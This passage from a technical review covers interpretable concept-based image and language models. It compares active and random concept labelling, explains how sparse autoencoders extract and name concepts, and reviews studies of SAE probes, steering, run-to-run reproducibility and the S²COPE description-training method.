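| Per round, on CelebA | Images drawn | Possible labels | Labels requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 60 | 2,340 | all 2,340 |
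| active | 95 | 3,705 | the 2,340 most uncertain |

Both versions therefore use the same number of individual labels, equivalent to labeling 340 images completely. The active version spreads them over as many as 515 images (40 at the start and 95 in each round). It is also only mildly selective, collecting 63% of the candidate labels and skipping only those the model predicts most confidently.

Concept F1 hardly benefits:

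| Concept F1, random → active | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| DINO features | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.89 → 0.89 |

Active choice adds 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP, but with DINO it either makes no difference or loses up to 0.04. These are averages over three runs, so differences of 0.01 mean little. Disentanglement rose in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 0.05. This may be a real benefit, since labels for uncertain concepts could help the model separate concepts it confuses. However, the variation between runs is sometimes as large as the gain.

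A better rule for choosing might help more. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compared several rules on a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using ten concepts such as "helpfulness" and "safety". GPT-4o supplied the labels in place of people. Requesting the labels with the highest predicted variance brought no clear benefit over random choice. The best rule was *expected information gain*. If $p$ is the probability of a concept under one plausible version of the model, and $H$ is the entropy, the gain from a label is

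$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

Suppose two versions of a model give "crest" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same photograph. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain from a label is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 0.5, perhaps because the photograph is blurred, the average is still 0.5 but the expected gain is zero. A rule based only on the average probability can't distinguish these cases.

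In the model of Laguna and colleagues, the network outputs the variance, which can stay high for an ambiguous text no matter how many labels people add. VH-CBM's variance comes from a Gaussian process and falls as people label similar images, so the poor result for variance doesn't directly apply there.

Actively choosing which examples to label probably helps most for rare concepts. In the robotics study *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), it helped more when positive examples were harder to find. Random choice worked well for common concepts such as "near".

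Spreading the same number of labels over more images may help. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares two ways of using a tenth of the concept labels for CIFAR-100, with labels generated by CLIP. For a CBM with yes-or-no concepts, labels scattered over all images gave a task accuracy of 60.3%, while complete labels for a tenth of the images gave 53.7%. The paper's own model, which learns typical combinations of concepts, did about equally well with both (60.9% and 61.2%), perhaps because complete labels show which concepts occur together. However, scattered labels take people more time, because they have to look at ten times as many images to give the same number of labels.

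### What the labels cost in practice

For CUB, 340 photographs with 112 concepts each need 38,080 labels, whether the choice is active or random. At the crowdworker's pace used earlier, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Labelled photographs | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40, VH-CBM's starting set | 4,480 | about 3 |
| 200, one per species, SSCBM's smallest set | 22,400 | 13–16 |
| 340, VH-CBM's final set | 38,080 | 22–28 |
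| all 4,800 in the training set | 537,600 | 310–390 |

Three or four working days of labelling is realistic for a small team, but the count of 340 images leaves out those used for validation. Debole and colleagues chose each method's settings by concept F1 on a validation set, which for CUB has about 1,200 photographs. Labelling those takes another 134,400 judgements, about three and a half times as many as the training images need. Someone with only 340 labelled images would have to use the published settings or set some images aside for validation, and might get worse results. The precision audit described earlier would add about a day.

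The budget also looks more effective on CUB than it would on other datasets, because CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. The 38,080 labels outnumber the entries in the full table of species and attributes. A random 340 photographs would include about 165 of the 200 species, so their labels would cover most of the table. An embedding that groups birds by species is then enough to predict the concepts. This may be one reason DINO does so well on CUB but not on CelebA, where each face has its own labels.

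### Where the approach fails

If two birds have nearly the same embedding but only one wears a leg band, the kernel gives them nearly the same score, and more labels won't separate them. Self-supervised training can produce features that ignore the concept in this way. DINO's student learns to give matching outputs for different views of an image, so if the views differ in colour, training rewards the network for ignoring colour. Features that stay the same when the pose changes are good for recognising a wing but may be poor for recognising "flying".

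A related weakness of the kernel is that it uses a single length scale per concept value, so a difference in background counts as much as an equally large difference in the crest. A linear probe can give more weight to the direction that matters for the concept, which may be why it sometimes does better. A quick check before a large labelling effort is to find pairs of similar images that differ in the concept and see whether a probe can separate them.

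**Rare concepts.** A concept present in 1% of images appears in about three or four of 340 random ones. There is about a 3% chance that those 340 contain no examples of it, and a 67% chance that the starting set of 40 contains none. Until a positive example is labelled, there is no evidence of where the concept lies, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty reflects only the distance from labelled images. A person may have to search for positive examples. This makes the concept more common in the training data than in the full set of images, so the model's predicted probabilities need checking against a random sample.

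**Unusual inputs.** Far from all labelled images, a Gaussian process falls back on its average score and reports a high variance. The linear layer still produces an answer, so a user has to check the variance to notice the problem. Images that are unusual in only one respect are harder to catch. A blue jay with a yellow crown probably lies close to ordinary blue jays in the embedding, so the model may report a blue crown with low variance. Debole and colleagues measured calibration on test images from the same collections as the training images, so their measurements wouldn't reveal such errors.

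A concept label doesn't record which part of the image justifies it. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a concept embedding model that correctly detected a lamp's shade, although the strongest evidence for its answer came from the stem. They ask people to outline the relevant region as well as label the concept. Their model, EA-CBM, computes a map of evidence for each concept and uses the map's average as the concept's value. They train it to concentrate the evidence inside the outline, and to lower the value more when the outlined region is obscured than when another part of the image is.

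With labels and outlines for 5% of the training images, EA-CBM located concepts better than all twelve competing models on all six datasets that had outlines, by 3.4 to 29.3 points. Its task accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the version with full annotation. The outlines give it an advantage at locating concepts, and drawing one takes longer than answering yes or no, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with 5% of yes-or-no labels. But if a model may be recognising the species and copying its attributes, a few hundred outlines could be more useful than several times as many yes-or-no labels.

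## Extracting concepts with sparse autoencoders and naming them afterwards

The methods described so far start with a list of words and look for matching patterns in the data. Such a list includes some concepts that no photograph can show, and it may leave out others that the network relies on. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* cites a project that extracted concepts from the chess engine AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Human players would have had trouble listing those concepts in advance.

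The alternative is to extract concepts from a trained network's activations and name them afterwards. Extraction needs no concept labels, only unlabelled examples, although the network itself usually learned from task labels or captions that people supplied.

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, automatic concept-based explanation (ACE), in 2019. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of road, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept, and a person can look at what its segments have in common. ACE then fits a concept activation vector to each group to measure how much the concept matters for the class. Clustering puts each segment in only one group, so a segment that is both red and striped counts towards only one of those concepts. It is also hard to find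 a set of clusters complete enough to recover the network's predictions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead describes each set of activations as a sum of several concepts. It has $m$ hidden units, often many more than the number of activations in the layer. For activations $a$, it computes the unit values $h$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E(a - b) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\, d_j$$

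ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to unit $j$. Training learns the directions, the matrix $W_E$ and the constants $b$ and $b_E$ by minimising

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

averaged over the examples. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty rewards using few units for each example. Ideally, each unit then responds to one concept.

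SAEs have many units because, according to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks represent more concepts than they have activations. Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three concepts, in directions 120 degrees apart: crest (1, 0), black face (−0.5, 0.87) and webbed feet (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE has learned these directions and also uses them as the rows of $W_E$, with both constants at zero. Each concept in the photo has a strength of 2.

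| Photo shows | Activations | Unit values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a crest | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| a crest and a black face | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |

In the first photo, the other two units each get −1 before ReLU, which turns it into zero. The SAE therefore recovers the crest exactly, even though three concepts share two activations. In the second photo, the two concepts partly cancel, and the SAE activates each at half its actual strength. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2 for the first photo and 1.2 for the second. The method therefore works best when few concepts occur together.

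Newer versions control sparsity differently. *TopK* SAEs keep only the $k$ largest unit values, and *JumpReLU* SAEs set a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

For CUB, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* trained an SAE with 512 units on 512 activations, and about 8 units were active per photograph. For ImageNet, it used 8,192 units on 2,048 activations, with about 39 active. The reconstructions recovered about 98% of the original network's accuracy on CUB and about 97% on ImageNet. Extraction still takes some human judgement, because no single setting worked for every dataset and the researchers adjusted the settings by hand, partly by looking at the images that activated randomly chosen units.

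### Naming by the nearest word

An extracted unit is only a number and a direction, as are the concepts that Steerling-8B learned without labels. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, found a cheap way to name units when the activations come from CLIP. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a direction for "striped" should lie close to CLIP's embedding of the word. They embedded the 20,000 most common English words and gave each unit the closest one:

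$$\text{name}_j = \arg\max_{v}\; \cos\big(d_j,\, E_T(v)\big)$$

where $E_T(v)$ is the embedding of word $v$. They trained the SAE once, on a general collection of web images, and used the same named units for four classification tasks.

This procedure gives every unit a name, whether or not a good one exists. Rao and colleagues describe two units for bridges that were both named "bridge". When they removed that word from the list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" produced more precise names than the original. The weakness is clearer on specialised tasks. When *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* applied the method to a photograph of a great grey shrike, the main reasons for the wrong answer included "kramer" and "flea". For a melanoma, the reasons were "magnesium" and "ted".

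### Naming from the strongest examples

The other approach is to show a language model the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask what they have in common. This doesn't require activations from CLIP. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives GPT-4.1 ten strongly activating images, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate the unit. Half of the non-activating images are random, and half are as similar as possible to the activating ones, so that the model has to detect fine differences. GPT-4.1 isn't allowed to use class names, and the pipeline merges units whose names mean almost the same thing. For the shrike, the resulting concepts included "black mask across eyes" and "white wingbars on gray wings". *Concepts from Representations* also has a multimodal model summarise the most strongly activating images, but for an SAE trained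 on CLIP's embeddings.

These names read much better, but they can still be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model unit that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but whose automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In the skin-lesion images, the highlighting seems to have misled GPT-4.1, which named some concepts after skin tone when the highlighted region was the skin around a mole.

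A name can also fit the strongest examples and fail elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit named for mentions of living rooms that detected the phrase in English text with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations this fell to 0.64, because the French phrase didn't activate the unit at all. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a related problem called *absorption*. An SAE may have one unit for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general unit may then stay inactive on "lion" because the specific one activates instead. The general unit's name then has good precision but poor recall, and nobody would notice the poor recall from the unit's strongest examples, which all start with L.

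### Scoring the names

*Detection scoring* tests a unit's name by asking a language model to use it to predict which texts activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that activated each unit and 100 that didn't. Across an SAE with about 32,000 units, the average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the names scored below 0.62.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts makes a mediocre name look more useful than it is. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of texts, and predictions based on its name are right 72% of the time for both active and inactive texts. Among 10,000 texts, someone using the name would pick out 72 of the 100 active texts and 2,772 inactive ones, so nearly all of their picks would be wrong.

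In a second method, the language model predicts how strongly each held-out text activates the unit, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Both methods measure whether a name describes the unit, but they rely on a language model's interpretation of the name, so the unit still has to be compared with human labels if people are going to read the explanations.

Rao and colleagues asked people to look at the images that most strongly activated each unit and judge whether they had something in common and whether the unit's name described it. Participants rated SAE units as more consistent and better named than CLIP's own neurons, but units whose directions lay far from any word often had no recognisable meaning. The cosine similarity between a unit and its name is therefore a useful first filter.

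On a collection of scenes with human-labelled attributes, however, the SAE units matched the labels less well than a direct CLIP search for each attribute's name. Rao and colleagues measured overlap with the labels as the number of matches divided by the number of items in either set, which was 18.3% for the SAE units and 22.0% for the CLIP search. Using CLIP alone is also simpler if the names are already known.

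An intervention by Rao and colleagues gives better evidence for the names. They trained a model to tell land birds from water birds on images in which the background always matched the bird, then kept only the concepts related to birds. On test images where the background no longer indicated the type of bird, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. Keeping only the other concepts lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds, which is much easier than distinguishing a crest from a crown.

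### Replacing the units with newly labelled concepts

Rao and colleagues feed the SAE's unit values directly into a linear predictor. With activations from CLIP's ResNet-50, the predictor reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as a linear classifier on the raw activations (73.3%). But the predictor had 8,192 concepts available, far more than the number of activations, and even random concepts can preserve accuracy when they outnumber the activations. When *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* limited explanations to about five concepts, the same approach reached only 46.7%.

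That paper's own method, M-CBM, treats each name as a guess and discards the SAE units once they have names. GPT-4.1 then labels images for each named concept, and a new extractor is trained on those labels. The SAE still reduces the labelling work, because its activations indicate which images are likely to contain the concept. For each concept, the pipeline selects up to 500 images that strongly activate the unit and an equal number that don't. Naming and labelling together cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 concepts on CUB and $420 for the 2,648 on ImageNet.

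GPT-4.1's labels matched CUB's human labels 69.5% of the time when it judged 25 images at once and 74.0% when it judged them one at a time. Judging images one at a time would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Showing GPT-4.1 example images of the concept helped, since accuracy without them was 65.9%. CUB's labels contain many mistakes, so the true accuracy may be higher, but GPT-4.1's labels are still rather weak. In a related test, it reported the concept in about a fifth of the images that CUB labels as lacking it.

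The same test replaced a fifth of the example images with images of a different concept, and GPT-4.1's labels hardly changed. This suggests that GPT-4.1 relies more on the concept's name than on the images. That helps readers, who also rely on the name. But if the name misdescribes the SAE unit, the new concept will match the name instead of the unit, and the concept-based model will no longer explain what the original network had learned.

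The next table compares task accuracy when about five concepts, on average, account for 95% of the evidence for or against a class. The skin lesion figures weight each diagnosis equally.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP model | 48.1% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
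| VLG-CBM, checking every concept on every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

M-CBM's lead supports the idea that a network's own concepts are better for its task than a list written in advance. The comparison uses a modified VLG-CBM because the original checks each concept only on images of certain classes. On CUB, the original came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with one or two concepts per answer, even when the concept names were nonsense such as "bird pizza".

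Nonsense names also worked fairly well in M-CBM. With three to five concepts per explanation, the real names gave higher accuracy, but with ten or more the difference nearly disappeared. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, also shows that task accuracy is a weak test of the concepts. On CUB, task accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%, but the concept AUC, which measures agreement with each language model's own labels, fell from 0.90 to 0.74. On ImageNet, the open model produced vaguer names, the list shrank to 1,768 concepts, and accuracy dropped to 56.8%.

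### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Naming and checking thousands of units is expensive, and most tasks need far fewer. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select a small set of units first and name them last. Their method starts with a fixed network, an SAE trained on its activations, and a *teacher*, an ordinary classifier trained with task labels on the same network. It then adds one concept at a time:

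1. Fit a linear model that predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far. The *residual* $R$ is what it fails to predict.
2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals and find the places in them that the teacher relies on but the current concept model ignores.
3. Make a shortlist of the SAE units that are most active in those places.
4. Add the unit on the shortlist that best matches the residual, and retrain the concept model.
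5. Stop when the concept model is almost as accurate as the teacher, or when further concepts no longer help.

Step 4 scores unit $j$ by

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

where $c_j$ lists the unit's values on all the inputs. Suppose the residuals for one class on three photographs are 2, 0 and 1. A unit with the values 1, 0 and 0 scores 2, while a unit that is equally active on all three scores 3/1.73 = 1.73. The first unit wins because its activity is concentrated where the error is largest. On a set of ten easy image classes, one round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped to recognise chainsaws, and a later one added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

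The final predictor trains on randomly shortened versions of the list that always keep the concepts chosen first, so it can make a prediction from a few concepts and use more only when its confidence is low. It reached 90% confidence for a gorilla with two concepts and 95% for a polar bear with 14.

Stammer and colleagues also tried choosing the units at random. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy relative to the teacher.

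| Dataset | Concepts selected | Gap | Concepts chosen at random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20, animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7, skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

Selection usually reduces the number of concepts by a lot, but it makes a large difference to accuracy only on the skin lesion dataset. On the other five datasets, random units are about as accurate once there are enough of them. The selected concepts are more coherent. Their strongest examples have an average similarity score of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for random units.

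On two text datasets, news topics and sentences from biomedical abstracts, AnyBottle matched its teacher with 94 and 100 concepts, respectively. This result depends on having a good teacher. When the teacher was a language model that answered the biomedical task without being trained on it, AnyBottle reached 43.8%, while a linear classifier on all the active SAE units reached 70.9%.

A short list makes human checking realistic. At 100 photographs per concept, checking the precision of Imagenette's 34 concepts takes 3,400 judgements, or two to three hours at the crowdworker's pace used earlier. Checking all 8,192 units of the SAE would take around 500 hours. The short list also lets AnyBottle use a more careful naming method, an automated agent called MAIA that edits images to test, for example, whether a unit responds to colour or shape. But Stammer and colleagues haven't verified MAIA's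 names. They also point out that the selection copies the teacher. If the teacher uses a misleading shortcut, the concept list will contain it too.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEs might also help people who already have a concept in mind and a few labels for it. If one SAE unit matches the concept, a probe only has to find that unit, which should take fewer examples than learning a direction from thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probe picks the 16 or 128 units whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, then fits a logistic regression to them.

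One experiment compared two sets of methods. The first contained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and the second added SAE probes. For each task, the method with the highest AUC on validation data was applied to new examples. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the second set gave slightly worse results on average than the first.

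| Difficulty | How they varied it | Average benefit from SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | none |
| unbalanced labels | 5% to 95% positive examples | none |
| wrong labels | up to half the labels flipped | none |
| changed inputs | 8 tasks, with changes such as translation | ordinary probes often better |

Validation data would have been misleading in the tests with wrong labels and changed inputs, so the study compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. It also examined an earlier report that SAE probes slightly outperform ordinary ones. The probes in that report used the whole text, not just its last token. Whole-text SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets against ordinary probes that used only the last token, but on 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

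These results are discouraging for someone with few labels, because that is where SAEs should have helped most. The results concern language models, and they don't rule out that better SAEs would help. However, in a comparison of eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In a more favourable result, the output of a single SAE unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and in many of those cases the dataset was wrong. Judgements from a panel of three language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. On those disputed sentences, the unit matched the panel much more often than logistic regression did, as expected, since the regression was trained on the wrong labels. Over all the sentences, the unit and the regression were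 about equally accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also have revealed the labelling errors.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. It tested *detection*, deciding whether a text contains the concept, and *steering*, changing the activations to make the model write about the concept. A language model wrote the test texts and 144 training examples for each concept, half of them positive. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

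The simplest supervised method subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{a \in H^+} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{a \in H^-} a$$

Projecting a text's activations onto the resulting direction $w$ gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model. The steering score in the table runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text.

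| Method | Uses the 144 examples | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference of averages | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| asking a language model | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE unit chosen with the examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| counting words | yes | 0.914 | – |
| SAE unit chosen by its name | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | yes | – | 0.615 |

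For steering, "asking" means putting an instruction to include the concept in the prompt.

The 500 concepts came from the automatic names of the SAE units, so an AUC of 0.695 means that a typical unit is poor at detecting the concept it is named after. Searching with labelled examples often found a different unit in the same SAE that detected the concept well, so much of the problem lies in the names. Wu and colleagues add that the names tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But anyone with 144 labelled examples can skip the SAE and subtract two averages, which worked slightly better. The high score for counting words suggests that the concept could be detected in most of the test texts from their vocabulary alone.

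A method that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer it well. In the table, the linear probe is among the best methods for detection but the worst for steering. Choosing a better-matching SAE unit improved detection by 0.22 but didn't improve steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results understate how well SAEs work. They named units with existing labels, the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts. For each unit-tag pair, they measured how well the unit's activity predicted the tag, using a version of F1 that makes rare and common tags comparable. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and units with little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best pairs, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. The selected units steered the model almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting.

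This result is useful for anyone whose data come with tags, because existing records can supply the names without new labelling. However, Wu and colleagues tested a different question: they fixed the concepts first, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs that matched best. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that an SAE contains some units that steer well, but a user who needs one particular concept may not find it among them.

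### The case for finding unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs may be worse at detecting or steering a concept that someone has already named. They recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has named yet, such as what biases a model's decisions or which properties of patients' records predict their health. A supervised probe can't do this, because someone has to identify a concept before they can label examples of it.

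Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE unit that distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to a flaw in the dataset. The machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They then found the same flaw without an SAE, by training an ordinary probe and looking at the words and symbols that activated it most. An ordinary probe gives only one direction per task, though, while an SAE can separate several properties that all predict the answer. That advantage is plausible, but their comparisons didn't measure it.

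The reply also suggests using SAEs to find concepts and probes to detect them. Once an SAE has found a promising concept, a person can label some examples of it and train an ordinary probe, which the comparisons suggest will detect the concept at least as well as the SAE does.

### Different runs find different concepts

An SAE is less convincing as a list of a network's concepts if retraining it produces a different list. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. Because units have no fixed order, the researchers paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the directions $d_j$. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity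 of at least 0.7.

In SAEs with about 32,000 units trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, 42% of the units were shared. In SAEs with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unshared units also represent recognizable concepts, though shared units have better names on average. One unshared unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would find, so a concept's absence from the list doesn't show that the network lacks it.

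Smaller SAEs, fewer active units and longer training all increase the agreement. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of the unit values also agree more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of the units were shared. But a smaller SAE has room for fewer concepts, so some of this stability comes with a loss of detail.

Other remedies change the training. Paulo and Belrose mention a method that trains two SAEs together and rewards them for learning similar units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the *archetypal* SAE, which Fel and colleagues designed in 2025 to extract more stable concepts from large vision models. This SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which limits how much runs can differ. A simpler option is to train several SAEs and keep only the units they share,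 but this loses concepts like the court citations.

Two SAEs can perform similarly and still have different units, so their units need to be compared directly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". When an SAE is retrained after adding data or updating the network, the new units need new names, and human checks of the old units carry over only to new units that closely match them.

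## Learning concepts by contrast and by prediction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns whatever helps reconstruct a network's activations, and its units are named afterwards. Two newer methods use training signals closer to what people use concepts for. S²COPE rewards descriptions that distinguish an image from others. Predictive Concept Decoders reward concepts that help predict the text that follows. Neither method needs concept labels to learn its concepts.

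Attempts to shape concepts with a self-supervised signal go back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks (2018), whose *reconstruction loss* requires the concept values to contain enough information to redraw the image. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021), Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues added a second signal. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle from its concepts. This raised the accuracy of answers computed from the concepts by only 0.1 to 1.6 points on four datasets. In BotCL, Wang and colleagues replaced the reconstruction loss with a contrastive loss, though this loss uses class labels. The change raised task accuracy on CUB from 69.3% to 74.0%, but on drawings with known contents, a single BotCL concept often covered several different shapes. The concepts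 these methods learn also have no names, and *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) adds that concepts from self-explaining models may absorb noise from one kind of image and then fail on another.

### How S²COPE learns to describe images

The concepts in Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, are words from the start. A vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, writes descriptions of unlabelled images, and training makes the descriptions more distinctive. The training set is small, with 1,300 wildlife photographs from a collection called iNaturalist and no species names. Each round of training has four steps:

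1. The generator, Qwen3-VL, writes 16 varied descriptions of each photograph. Each one lists several concepts, such as the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak.
2. A separate CLIP model, which stays fixed, scores each description by how well it picks its own photograph out of a batch.
3. The 16 descriptions form 120 possible pairs. Xiang and colleagues keep the 16 pairs with the widest gaps in score, and treat the higher-scoring description in each pair as the preferred one.
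4. The generator trains on these preferences, which makes it more likely to write descriptions like the preferred ones.

The score of a description $c$ for its photograph $x$ is

$$R(c, x) = \log \frac{e^{\,t_c \cdot v_x/\tau}}{\sum_{x' \in B} e^{\,t_c \cdot v_{x'}/\tau}}$$

where $t_c \cdot v_x$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the description and the photograph, $B$ is the batch and $\tau$ is 0.07. The batch has 1,300 images, so each description competes against the entire training set.

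Suppose instead that a batch has only three photographs, of a cardinal, a tanager and a duck, and that the generator has written three descriptions of the cardinal. The similarities below are invented.

| Description of the cardinal | Cardinal | Tanager | Duck | Cardinal's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red bird on a branch | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.49 | −0.72 |
| red bird with a crest and a black face | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
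| red parrot with a crest | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.71 | −0.35 |

The first description matches the cardinal best, but it scores lowest because it matches the tanager equally well. The second scores highest because it mentions what only the cardinal has. The third scores higher than the first, which is true, even though the third is false because a cardinal isn't a parrot.

The training in step 4 uses direct preference optimisation, the method on which Penaloza and colleagues based their loss for unreliable concept labels. If $c_w$ is the preferred description in a pair and $c_l$ the other one, the loss is

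$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(c_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator's probability of writing a description, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is that probability before the current round, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the preferred description becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, the loss falls only to 0.66, so training continues to change the generator. Ten rounds take 22 hours on eight graphics processors.

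To classify images in a new dataset, Xiang and colleagues first use the trained generator to describe the dataset's training images. They collect the concepts from these descriptions in a bank and remove near-duplicates. CLIP then scores every image against every concept in the bank, and these scores serve as the concept values, as in LaBo. A logistic regression, trained on task labels, predicts the classes from them.

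### What the accuracy results show

Xiang and colleagues compared S²COPE with four methods that match images to written descriptions, including Label-free CBM, LaBo and TextSpan. TextSpan starts from a ready-made list of descriptions, while the other three use class names or class labels to build their concepts.

| Dataset | Best of the four methods | Generator before training | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
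| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 73.9% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 82.1% | 74.8% | 85.1% |
| Galaxy10 (shapes of galaxies) | 53.6% | 54.1% | 66.5% |
| Gravity Spy (plots of gravitational-wave data) | 83.1% | 60.8% | 83.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 71.0% | 65.3% | 79.3% |
| OrganCMNIST (CT scans) | 78.9% | 68.1% | 91.4% |
| OrganMNIST3D (CT scans) | 65.2% | 58.4% | 70.2% |
| FairFace (age groups) | 53.5% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

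S²COPE wins on all eight, by an average of 7.37 points over the best of the four. It gains an average of 14.6 points over the same generator before training. The generator trained only on wildlife, yet it described galaxies and CT scans without further training.

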